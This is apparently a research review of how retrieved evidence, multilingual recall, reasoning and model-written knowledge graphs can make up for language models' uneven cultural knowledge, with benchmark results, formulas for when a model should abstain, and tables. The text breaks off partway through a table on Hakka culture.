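# Retrieved Evidence and Parametric Fallback as Substitutes for Missing Cultural Knowledge in Language Models

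## Cultural knowledge, model memory and retrieved text

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in a very large body of text. It learns facts during this training, so it can answer many questions without being given a document. The knowledge it can produce from its trained weights alone is called parametric knowledge. Because the training text covers some cultures heavily and others hardly at all, parametric knowledge is uneven in the same way.

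One remedy for missing cultural knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. RAG searches a collection for text related to the question and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. The added passages, facts or search results are the retrieved evidence. The other option is to let the model answer from whatever its weights hold. Whether either can make up for the missing knowledge depends partly on what kind of knowledge it is and whether the model really lacks it.

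### What counts as cultural knowledge

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, their datasets define it implicitly. A paper that tests questions about food, for example, measures knowledge of food, which the survey calls a proxy for culture. The group of people studied, most often defined by country or language, is also a proxy.

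For retrieval, it is useful to sort these proxies by how likely someone is to have written the answer down. Facts about artefacts and institutions are easy to retrieve because they are likely to be in writing. For example, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on which Mexican state has the *memela* as a traditional dish, and the answer, Puebla, comes from a Wikipedia article.

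Everyday habits are harder. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *BLEnD* that such habits are common knowledge locally but uncommon in the online sources that models train on. A typical question in the paper is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" These questions don't always have one right answer. Five local people answered each question, and the most popular answer received 3.16 of the five votes on average.

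Social norms are another kind of cultural knowledge. In one story from *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he liked the meal. According to the dataset, this is not acceptable in Egypt, where a guest leaves a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation. To judge the story correctly, a model needs this rule and must also recognize that Michael broke it.

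Five tests built on such questions recur in the research:

- BLEnD covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions, with 52,600 question-answer pairs in 13 languages. Some, such as Amharic and Hausa, are low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text exists for training or retrieval.
- NormAd covers the acceptability of behaviour, in about 2,600 short stories from 75 countries.
- *CLIcK*, by Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), covers Korean culture and language, with 1,995 multiple-choice questions drawn from official exams and a textbook.
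- LatamQA, the dataset by Karmim and colleagues, covers 20 Latin American countries, with more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model generated from Wikipedia articles.
- *MSQA*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), covers native-language facts, with 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 language groups, each with a single verifiable answer.

NormAd's score can mislead because it combines two decisions, whether a norm applies to a story and whether the action in the story conforms to it. The two are combined because the third answer option, "neither", is for stories paired with a rule that does not bear on them. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) separated the decisions in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* and found a difference that the combined score hides: when the prompt gives only a country, models do little better than chance at judging whether the norm applies,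 but well above chance at judging whether the action conforms.

### Why rare facts drop out of memory

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) provide the classic evidence in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a structured database of facts, and tested ten models of the time on them. The questions covered facts such as who directed a given film or where a given person was born. They used each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often people discuss it online.

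Larger models did only slightly better on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-3 davinci-003 scored 19%. The larger models had mostly learned more about popular subjects. Retrieval helped far more on these questions. Given a single retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat the unaided davinci-003. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped little on popular subjects and sometimes hurt.

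Why should frequency matter so much? Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. The quality of recall followed a simple formula:

quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

P is the model's number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which approximates how often the topic appears in training text. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Across 16 models from four families, model size and topic frequency alone accounted for 60% of the variance.

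Under the proposed mechanism, a model must store more facts than it has separate dimensions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and recalling one brings interference from the others. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. The model recalls the fact only when its signal exceeds the interference. Smith and colleagues say their data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others. Their evidence concerns scholarly references, which are very different from wedding customs, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to bibliography.

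The claim that size is useless for rare facts needs some qualification. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews evidence that accuracy on rare facts rises in step with the logarithm of model size, with larger models getting rarer facts right. The two findings are partly compatible because a logistic curve rises slowly near the bottom. Its slope is q(1 − q), where q is the quality, which gives 0.13 at a quality of 0.15 and 0.25 at the halfway point. Because size enters as a logarithm, each further step also requires a tenfold increase in parameters. A model that does badly on a topic can therefore grow a good deal before the improvement shows.

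Page views also work better for some kinds of cultural knowledge than for others. A regional dish may have a Wikipedia page with a view count, but what families in Assam keep in the backyard probably does not, so the popularity studies may well understate the problem for everyday habits. Users also get little warning of these gaps. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) note in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* that models short of facts about underrepresented regions tend to make up an answer instead of declining to give one.

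### Absent knowledge and hard-to-reach knowledge

A model can answer a question wrongly even when its weights encode the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether a model lacked a fact or had encoded it but could not reliably recall it. They gave the model the original article, cut off just before the fact, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. If most of its gradable answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded. They then asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. (Where did Oasis play their first gig? Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?) They counted the fact as known only if the model could reliably answer all four.

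GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. Rare and popular facts differed mainly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

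When the models generated intermediate text before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. They also answered correctly for 5–20% of the facts that they did not appear to have encoded, which Calderon and colleagues attributed to inference, guesswork or facts that their encoding test had missed.

Which remedies can work depends on whether the model lacks a fact or has trouble recalling it. Longer reasoning or a better-aimed prompt can help it recall a fact without any outside text. If it lacks the fact, it may guess it or infer it from something related, but otherwise it needs a document that contains the fact.

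It remains unclear how much missing cultural knowledge belongs to each type. The high encoding rates may overstate how much cultural knowledge models encode, because they come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text. Even the least-visited fifth of its pages benefits from this preference. A model cannot encode a household custom that nobody has described online.

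### The steps of retrieval, and where each can fail

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, report a multiple-choice question about the most popular sport team in Ethiopia. The options were coffee, LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no documents, chose Real Madrid. The right answer is "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. A RAG system handles the question in five steps.

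1. Query. The system turns the question into search terms. It can include the answer options or leave them out, and "coffee" could easily send a search towards the drink. With a bad query, the evidence exists and is not found.
2. Search. The system matches the query against a collection. This may be a curated knowledge base, which somebody assembled in advance, or the open web through a search engine, which is called search grounding. Here the evidence may simply not exist, either because nobody wrote it down or because the collection lacks it. Or the search may rank it too low to return it.
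3. Selection. The system keeps the passages that look relevant, sometimes by having the model check each one. It can discard the right passage at this point, so that the evidence is again, in effect, not found. It can also keep a passage about the right country and the wrong situation, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues saw several times on NormAd.
4. Prompt. The system puts the surviving passages in front of the model together with the question. If they contradict the model's parametric knowledge, the result is a knowledge conflict. The evidence can now be in plain view and not used.
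5. Answer. The model writes its reply. It may take up the evidence and still not apply it properly, as when a model has the Egyptian rule about leaving food on the plate and approves of Michael's empty one.

That last failure used to be common even in an easy form. When Rao and colleagues put the relevant rule in the prompt, the best models of 2024 still judged fewer than 82% of the stories correctly, compared with more than 95% for people. The failure has since become much less common. Singh and colleagues measured 93% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a corrected version of the same test in November 2026.

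The system answered the Ethiopian question correctly with search grounding. Some versions that used a curated knowledge base also answered it correctly, although none of the passages they retrieved mentioned Ethiopian Coffee. In one version, the only passage was about sport in Ethiopia in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that this passage may have led the model to avoid teams from other countries.

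### Telling the text's contribution from the model's

That answer is an example of parametric fallback, in which the model answers from parametric knowledge, either because the prompt contains no usable evidence or despite the evidence it contains. When a reply follows a search, the user cannot easily tell that this has happened.

Researchers start by running the same questions twice. In the closed-book condition the model answers without documents, and in the open-book condition it answers with them. The difference is the context gain:

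context gain = open-book accuracy − closed-book accuracy

In 2026, Poulenard and colleagues raised the small model Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on LatamQA from 60.2% to 93.4%, a context gain of 33.2 points. The starting score overstates the model's recall, since random guessing among four options yields 25%. If the model either recalled an answer or guessed at random, a score of 60.2% would correspond to recalling about 47% of the answers.

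Context gain is also a net figure, so it can hide many correct answers that retrieval made wrong. In the 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, retrieval gave davinci-003 a gain of 7 points, with 17% of questions going from wrong to right and 10% going from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions that became right and only 14% of those that became wrong.

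Retrieved text is sufficient evidence if it contains enough information to determine the correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser standard, under which the text must support a plausible and definite answer, but that answer need not be true. This lets a system judge sufficiency without being given the correct answer. Under either standard, text can be on topic and still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text would be sufficient if it also mentioned that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

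Leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues could not attribute all of these successes to facts the models could already recall, because the models had got some of the same questions wrong closed-book (without retrieved text). A partial passage can help a model recall a fact stored in its weights, or rule out enough options for a lucky guess. The clearest evidence that retrieval supplied a missing fact is when a model cannot answer a question closed-book but can once it has sufficient evidence. Even then, the text may have helped the model recall a fact it had already learned.

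### What "standing in" could mean

In the weakest sense, a substitute for missing cultural knowledge only has to produce a correct answer to the current question. For example, a user asks about Ethiopian sport, and the system retrieves a page and answers correctly. Context gain measures this kind of success. Parametric fallback can achieve it too, when the model's weights contain the fact or the model guesses correctly.

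Equal reliability across cultures means that a person asking about Ethiopia should be able to trust the answer as much as a person asking about Spain. If retrieval adds ten points of accuracy for both countries, the answers improve but the gap between the countries stays the same. The gap could even grow, because cultural habits missing from the training text are often missing from the searchable web as well. Parametric fallback is unlikely to close it, since fallback relies on the same weights whose uneven coverage caused the gap. An average over all countries can hide these differences, so evaluations need to report accuracy for each culture.

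The most demanding sense is the ability to use the knowledge in situations that no passage describes. A model that has retrieved the Egyptian rule about plates might have to advise a guest at a buffet, or write a dinner scene that an Egyptian reader would find believable. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues distinguish propositional knowledge (knowing facts about a culture) from cultural fluency (writing like someone who has lived in it). Chen and colleagues treat the facts as necessary but not sufficient, because a model needs them to interpret a local reference reliably but may still apply them badly.

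## What models can answer from memory alone

Parametric fallback can make up for poor recall, but it cannot supply a fact that the weights lack, except by inference or luck. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning helped most with rare facts that the models had encoded. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for the most-visited. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of all the facts.

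Multiple-choice tests can make parametric fallback look better than it is. GPT-5 recalled fewer facts when Calderon and colleagues reversed the direction of the question, but most models did no worse on the reversed questions when they were given answer options. A model can therefore recognize an answer that it cannot produce, and chatbot users rarely supply options to choose from.

### The language of the question

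A model can recall a fact when asked in one language but not in another. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do You Know About My Nation?* with XNationQA, which covers 1,760 leaders, wars, monuments and national parks from nine countries: China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Spain, the UK and the US. The four-option multiple-choice questions ask when a leader was born, when a war began, or which region contains a park or UNESCO site. Each question is worded four ways in each of seven languages, for a total of 49,280 versions.

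The eight models in the main test date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Models usually did best when asked in English, often even about countries where another language dominates. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, located national parks correctly 97% of the time in English, 75% in Japanese and 60% in Chinese, averaged over all nine countries. But poor results in a language did not necessarily mean poor results on questions about the country where it is spoken. The models often scored higher on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain.

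Tanwar and colleagues also measured how much of a model's knowledge carries across languages:

total coverage = facts answered correctly in every language ÷ facts answered correctly in at least one

GPT-4 scored 63% for monuments and 28% for leaders, while most of the open models scored far lower, often near 5%. The measure probably underestimates GPT-4, which received only one four-option question per fact in each language. Random guessing would get a fact right in at least one of seven languages 87% of the time. Lucky guesses therefore inflate the denominator and make knowledge look less transferable across languages than it is.

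Some of the gap between languages also has little to do with knowledge. Mixtral-8x7B scored 9% on leaders in Hindi, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The test may favour English too, because Tanwar and colleagues took their lists of leaders, wars and places from English Wikipedia.

In *TALES* (2025), models answered 77% of questions about Indian culture correctly when asked in English. Accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower in Indian languages, and lowest in the low-resource ones. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked models the same open-ended questions in several languages. The cultural context of the answers changed with the language, and their quality was consistently lower in low-resource languages.

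Asking in another language does little if a model lacks the knowledge in every language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu, 2026) presents a test built from indigenous sources and verified by native speakers. Most models already lacked the knowledge in English. Switching to Igbo mainly made their language poorer and did not make their cultural knowledge significantly worse. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed better cultural knowledge in Igbo.

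### Searching memory in several languages

A model can translate a question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tried many versions of this on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, without giving them documents or retraining them.

They used two tests. ECLeKTic asks in 12 languages about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of them. CLIKE asks about facts that Wikipedia covers in all of its 13 languages. The best single-attempt method on ECLeKTic had the model first work out where the subject came from and which language was most likely to hold the information, then answer in that language. The detailed results, in per cent correct, were:

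| Method | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Think first, in the question's language | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| Go through English | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Work out the origin and choose a language | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| Do this 13 times and combine the answers | 59.3 | 75.0 |
| At least one of the 13 answers is right | 81.7 | 85.7 |

Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Thirteen attempts in the question's own language reached 50.6% on ECLeKTic, less than a single attempt in a well-chosen language. Telling the model the true source language gave only 51.0%, slightly less than having it work out the origin. Perhaps working out the origin brings related facts into the text before the answer, which can help recall.

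One question in Italian asked where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. Using English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires, an obvious guess for an Argentine lawyer. When it chose Spanish, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata. Another question, in Portuguese, asked which ingredient goes into the drink *gloriao* besides burnt sugar, boiled water and aguardente (a strong spirit). The model answered lemon zest when using English and coffee, the correct answer, when using Portuguese. Its Portuguese text also mentioned lemon peel before giving coffee as the answer, so its recall of the fact was not very reliable.

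The apparent conflict with XNationQA, where English usually gave the best results, probably arises because the two tests use different facts. XNationQA covers topics such as wars and heads of state, which are well documented in English, while ECLeKTic deliberately uses subjects that may have no English coverage.

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, also found support for using the culture's own language. They trained models to choose between English and an associated language for their reasoning, using only text the models had generated themselves. On CulturalBench, a set of 1,696 questions about 45 regions, the accuracy of the facts Qwen3-14B brought up while reasoning rose from 49% to 55% after this training. Unlike on school-level mathematics, the benefit of switching language did not shrink between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter models.

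The figure in the table's last row, more than four-fifths, is an upper bound on the share of ECLeKTic questions whose answers the weights hold, because thirteen attempts give a model many chances to guess. Thirteen attempts in the question's own language already include a right answer 71.6% of the time. Somebody also has to pick the right answer out of the thirteen, and majority voting can discard a local fact that appears in only one or two languages. Diskind and colleagues therefore tried telling the model that the majority might be wrong, but with a fixed set of languages this gained less than a point over voting.

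The gains may not extend to cultures with the least coverage, because every ECLeKTic fact has a Wikipedia article in a fairly well-resourced language, such as Spanish, Hindi or Korean.

### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can reason at length before they answer. The benefit is obvious for mathematics, where one step leads to the next, but less obvious for a question such as who the tenth king of Nepal was. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. All three can run with reasoning on or off, so the researchers could compare the same weights in both modes.

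The evaluation used 1,000 questions from each of two general tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for every model on both tests, often by more as the number of attempts grew. Pass@k nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The benefit was no larger for questions labelled as complex, so better recall is a more likely explanation than better step-by-step deduction.

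Part of the effect comes from generating more text. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with reasoning off, its accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Apparently the model can use the extra tokens for computation even when they mean nothing. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

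The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. In the Nepal example, the model answered wrongly without reasoning, but correctly named Birendra when it had the list of earlier kings. They call this factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the wanted one easier to recall.

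Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the gap. But a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

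Neither test is about culture, but the effect probably carries over to some extent for short factual questions. Ye and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's score on CulturalBench from 78.8% to 81.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 84.6% to 89.2%. On FORK, a test of food customs, Qwen3-32B gained 3.6 points, while the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions lost slightly. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) found that Qwen3 models did about equally well with and without reasoning on single facts, but clearly better with it when they had to combine several.

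The evidence for prompting models to reason is worse on questions that call for judgement. *SEA-NLI* (2026) asks whether a statement about Southeast Asian culture follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Prompts that asked for reasoning did worse than prompts that asked only for the answer, in part because the model treated small differences in wording as missing information and chose "neutral". In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), Tonga, Liu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points on IndoCulture, a test of everyday knowledge from 11 Indonesian provinces, and by 4.6 points on ArabCulture, which covers 13 Arab countries. However, this study is a poor guide to models trained to reason, because its twelve models were small ones from 2024, with at most 9 billion parameters, and most were not trained to follow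 instructions.

More generally, priming should also help less where coverage is thin, because it needs correct related facts. A model that cannot recall one wedding custom of a small community may well not know the others either, and is then more likely to prime itself with invented ones. This follows from both parts of Gekhman and colleagues' result, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

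### Context that a model writes

The experiment with extracted facts shows that a model can benefit from context it wrote itself. Tonga and colleagues went further and had one model write context for others. They prompted GPT-4o for knowledge of daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, and assembled the output into a Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph.

The graph consists of assertions, each linking one action to another. For example, somebody who buys groceries will next want to cook. The procedure has four steps:

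1. GPT-4o writes assertions for each of 65 subtopics, under headings such as food, weddings and death. It does this once in English and once in the country's main language.
2. For assertions about what people do next, it fills in the intermediate actions and adds what comes afterwards. This step runs three times, and the software merges actions that are nearly the same.
3. The software links the assertions into longer chains, called paths.
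4. When a smaller model faces a test question, a search by similarity of meaning selects five assertions or one path and places them in its prompt.

This produced 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in the other languages. Native speakers judged samples from each country and accepted 81–97% of the English assertions as correct, but only 71–85% of those in Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese. They also found many not specific enough to the country. Raters for Egypt judged the Arabic assertions culturally specific only 13% of the time, compared with 57% for the English ones.

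In the best case, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on ArabCulture with Arabic assertions in the prompt, and from 58.5% to 60.8% on IndoCulture with Indonesian ones. Average gains across the twelve models were smaller. The largest was 1.2 points, from Indonesian paths on IndoCulture. On ArabCulture the largest average gain was 0.4 points, and most kinds of added context lowered the average.

The Arabic assertions that helped Qwen2.5-7B made two other models less accurate. Gemma2-9B-IT fell from 57.3% to 42.9%, and Llama3.1-8B-IT fell from 49.3% to 37.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. One possible reason is that the graph includes Egypt but none of the other 12 Arab countries in the test. Giving a model text that is roughly on topic can make it less accurate than giving it no text.

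Results were better for short stories in English, where a retrieved path raised human ratings of cultural relevance for each of three models on each of three countries. The rating for Llama3.1-8B-IT's stories about Egypt rose from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10.

The smaller model uses the graph like any other retrieved evidence, but the graph contains parametric knowledge transferred from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o lacks knowledge of an Egyptian custom, the graph will either omit the custom or contain an invented one. An invented custom may do more harm than an ordinary wrong answer, because a retrieved passage looks like a source. Local people could check the graph to remove errors and add what is missing, but the new knowledge would then come from them.

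This method is least likely to work for the cultures that most need help. Tonga and colleagues chose relatively well-resourced cultures, partly because they assumed that models had already learned a good deal about them. That was sensible for a study of extraction, but it leaves open what GPT-4o would write about a culture that barely appeared in its training data.

### When to answer and when to abstain

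A model without evidence can also decline to answer. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs c, and "I don't know" is worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, then answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, and the model should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model needs to be right more than 50% of the time for answering to do more good than harm. In Diskind and colleagues' tests on ECLeKTic, direct answers were below that threshold at 38.4%, while a single attempt in a well-chosen language was just above it at 53.1%. If an error does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%, which even thirteen attempts don't reach. The lower threshold may be fine for a pub quiz, but someone asking what to wear to a funeral in another country needs something closer to the higher one.

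p is hard to estimate for a given question. The model's stated confidence is a poor guide, since Chen and colleagues found that models' stated confidence on cultural questions is high even when their answers are wrong. They also found that repeated sampling may produce a right answer without showing stable knowledge.

Disagreement between languages is a good reason to doubt a model's answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Diskind and colleagues found that searching through several languages raised the share of matching answers on CLIKE from 49.8% to 74.1%. The improvement in accuracy alone would have predicted 68.1%. Correct answers to the same question should match each other but not wrong ones, so most of the additional six points must be cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer in both languages.

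Closed-book accuracy on the same culture, language and kind of question, preferably measured without answer options, is a safer basis for deciding whether a model can answer from memory. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested 28 models on riddles and found that accuracy averaged 37.0% for high-resource languages and 12.7% for extremely low-resource ones. Riddles demand more than recall, so these figures should not serve as thresholds for ordinary questions, but they show why one rule based on a global average would be a bad idea. The amount of text in a language is also only a rough guide, because Sudanese Arabic was among the hardest cases despite Arabic's high-resource status.

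Falling back on memory is reasonable for well-documented facts on which the model has a good record, and for low-stakes questions where the user knows that the answer comes from memory. If the fact probably appears in the training text, searching in another language or reasoning for longer is worth trying first. For an undocumented household custom, or a local fact for which the answer changes with the language, the model should look for a document and abstain if it finds none. This rule will produce more refusals for Igbo customs than for Spanish ones. That is unequal service, but confidently inventing answers would also be unequal, and users would find it harder to notice.

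## Supplying known facts in the prompt or through training

When a model cannot answer from memory, the simplest remedy is to give it the fact. To measure how much the facts themselves help, researchers need questions whose answers are certain to be in the collection the system searches.

### An early test with quiz questions

In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) built CANDLE, a collection of statements about culture, from a crawl of English web pages. Their software searched eight billion sentences for mentions of a country, religion or occupation, kept those that made a general claim, and sorted them by topic, such as food or rituals. It then grouped sentences with the same meaning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised each of the roughly 60,000 groups in one sentence. One entry is that people in China wear white at funerals because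 the colour stands for mourning.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave GPT-3 (davinci-002) 500 multiple-choice questions from quiz websites. It answered 77.0% correctly closed-book and 81.4% with the two most similar CANDLE summaries in the prompt, a net gain of 22 correct answers, 11 of them about traditions and only one about food and drink. With two sentences from a collection GPT-3 had written itself, accuracy fell to 75.4%. Many of GPT-3's sentences were too vague to help, such as "Shoes are also very important in Chinese culture."

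The gain of 4.4 points is modest, but the quiz questions had no connection to CANDLE, so the collection may have contained nothing relevant to many of them. The result doesn't separate how much of a culture CANDLE covers from how much a relevant fact helps.

### Latin American facts as text and as triples

In September 2026, Poulenard and colleagues searched a collection that always held an article with the answer. It consisted of 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles, each the source of exactly one LatamQA question. They chose Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, because retrieval adds little when a model can already answer the questions. Tonga and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their graph of cultural assertions, which helped smaller models most and had modest or mixed results for larger ones.

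The main comparison covers three ways of supplying the facts:

- **Text passages.** The software splits each article into passages of up to 512 tokens and puts the five most similar to the question in the prompt.
- **Fact triples.** A language model first rewrites the articles as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (*memela*, traditional dish of, Puebla). The software merges duplicate names, which turns the triples into a knowledge graph, a network of about 336,000 nodes and 135,000 links. The search then scores every triple separately and lists the closest ones in the prompt, ignoring how they connect.
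- **Trained graph encoder.** A method called G-Retriever selects a connected piece of the graph. It looks for the piece with the highest value of (relevance of its nodes) − (cost of its links), so that it doesn't add links without good reason. A small neural network, the encoder, compresses this piece into a single vector. Qwen reads the vector as if it were an extra token at the start of the prompt, followed by the triples as text. The encoder learns from LatamQA questions with known answers, while Qwen's own weights stay fixed.

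Because the closed-book score was already 60.17%, it helps to look at the share of errors that each method removed:

errors removed = context gain ÷ (100 − closed-book accuracy)

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 60.17 | – |
| Fact triples | 75.60 | 38.7 |
| Trained graph encoder | 89.71 | 74.2 |
| Same encoder, graph built with the test questions in view | 91.41 | 78.4 |
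| Text passages | 93.38 | 83.4 |

Poulenard and colleagues put the graph encoder's error reduction at 72% in their abstract and 74% in their conclusion, and the accuracy scores support 74%. Their overall accuracy figures are also slightly higher than the averages of the eight topic results weighted by number of questions, which are 92.5% for text and 73.3% for triples. A difference of a point or two between methods may therefore mean little.

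Text did best overall, perhaps because a triple can leave out details. One LatamQA question is about which social group Chileans disparage with the word *flaite*. According to the answer, the word refers to lower-class people whom the speaker regards as maladjusted and aggressive, but also to vulgar behaviour by anyone of any social origin. A triple such as (*flaite*, refers to, lower-class people) would lose both the insult and the broader use. The extracting model also has to select facts before the questions are available. When Poulenard and colleagues gave it hints taken from the test questions, plain triples improved to 77.9% and the graph encoder to 91.4%. A real system could not use such hints, since it would need the users' questions in advance.

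The researchers also restricted each search to the one article that contained the answer, to separate errors caused by the search from errors caused by the evidence. Accuracy with text rose to 96.7%, so the search had caused about half of the errors that remained with text. Plain triples reached only 77.8% and the graph encoder 90.3%. Poulenard and colleagues conclude that turning text into triples is the main bottleneck. That fits the gap between the graph encoder and text, but it can't be the main reason plain triples did so badly, because the encoder used the same graph and scored 12 points higher.

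Training accounts for most of that difference. When Qwen received the connected piece of the graph only as text, without the trained vector, it scored 73.1%, lower than with unconnected triples. When a much simpler trained component replaced the encoder, it scored 89.5%, almost the same as with the full encoder. The graph's structure therefore seems to matter little for these questions, each of which depends on a single article. Training may have taught the system to use triples better. It may also have taught it to exploit patterns in the test, since the same language model wrote LatamQA's correct and wrong answers and could have left telltale differences between them. Training a vector without any retrieved facts would have helped to separate these explanations, but Poulenard and colleagues report no such run.

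Graphs still have some advantages over text. The graph needed an average of 875 tokens of context per question, compared with 2,814 for text, and a person can inspect or correct a single triple. The graph encoder also scored higher than text on food, 93.0% to 87.4%, perhaps because articles about dishes share so much vocabulary that a text search confuses them. The trained component worked in Portuguese without further training, raising accuracy on literature questions from 53.4% to 91.2%, compared with 93.2% for text. However, that test used only 397 articles, and Portuguese is very close to Spanish.

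In closed-book tests published in March 2026, Karmim and colleagues found that Mistral-large, the best of nine models, answered 85.4% of the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America correctly. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, scored higher when given text passages, although on a smaller selection of questions. When asked in Spanish, all nine models scored 2 to 10 points higher on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America. Poulenard and colleagues' results don't show whether retrieval closes this gap, because they are broken down by topic rather than by country and don't include questions about Spain.

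### Hakka culture at six levels of difficulty

Most LatamQA questions test single facts. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to test more than that with questions about the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan. They compiled an encyclopedia of 2,029 entries from reference books and online archives, and added 1,693 entries from a Ministry of Education knowledge base. They generated 36,522 draft questions from these entries, and experts in Hakka language and culture revised the drafts and cut them to 10,158.

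The questions follow Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks mental tasks from remembering up to creating. A remembering question might ask for the main Hakka settlements in one county, while a creating question might ask for the design of an art exhibition. In the open-book condition, the system could search once per question. It normally supplied up to three passages of about 150 tokens each and could open a full entry if these weren't enough. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the context gains for all three models, were:

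| Level | Gemini 2.5 Flash, closed-book (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, open-book (%) | Gain, Gemini | Gain, GPT-4.1 mini | Gain, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 76.55 | 96.69 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| Understanding | 86.18 | 96.16 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Applying | 82.34 | 92.44 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
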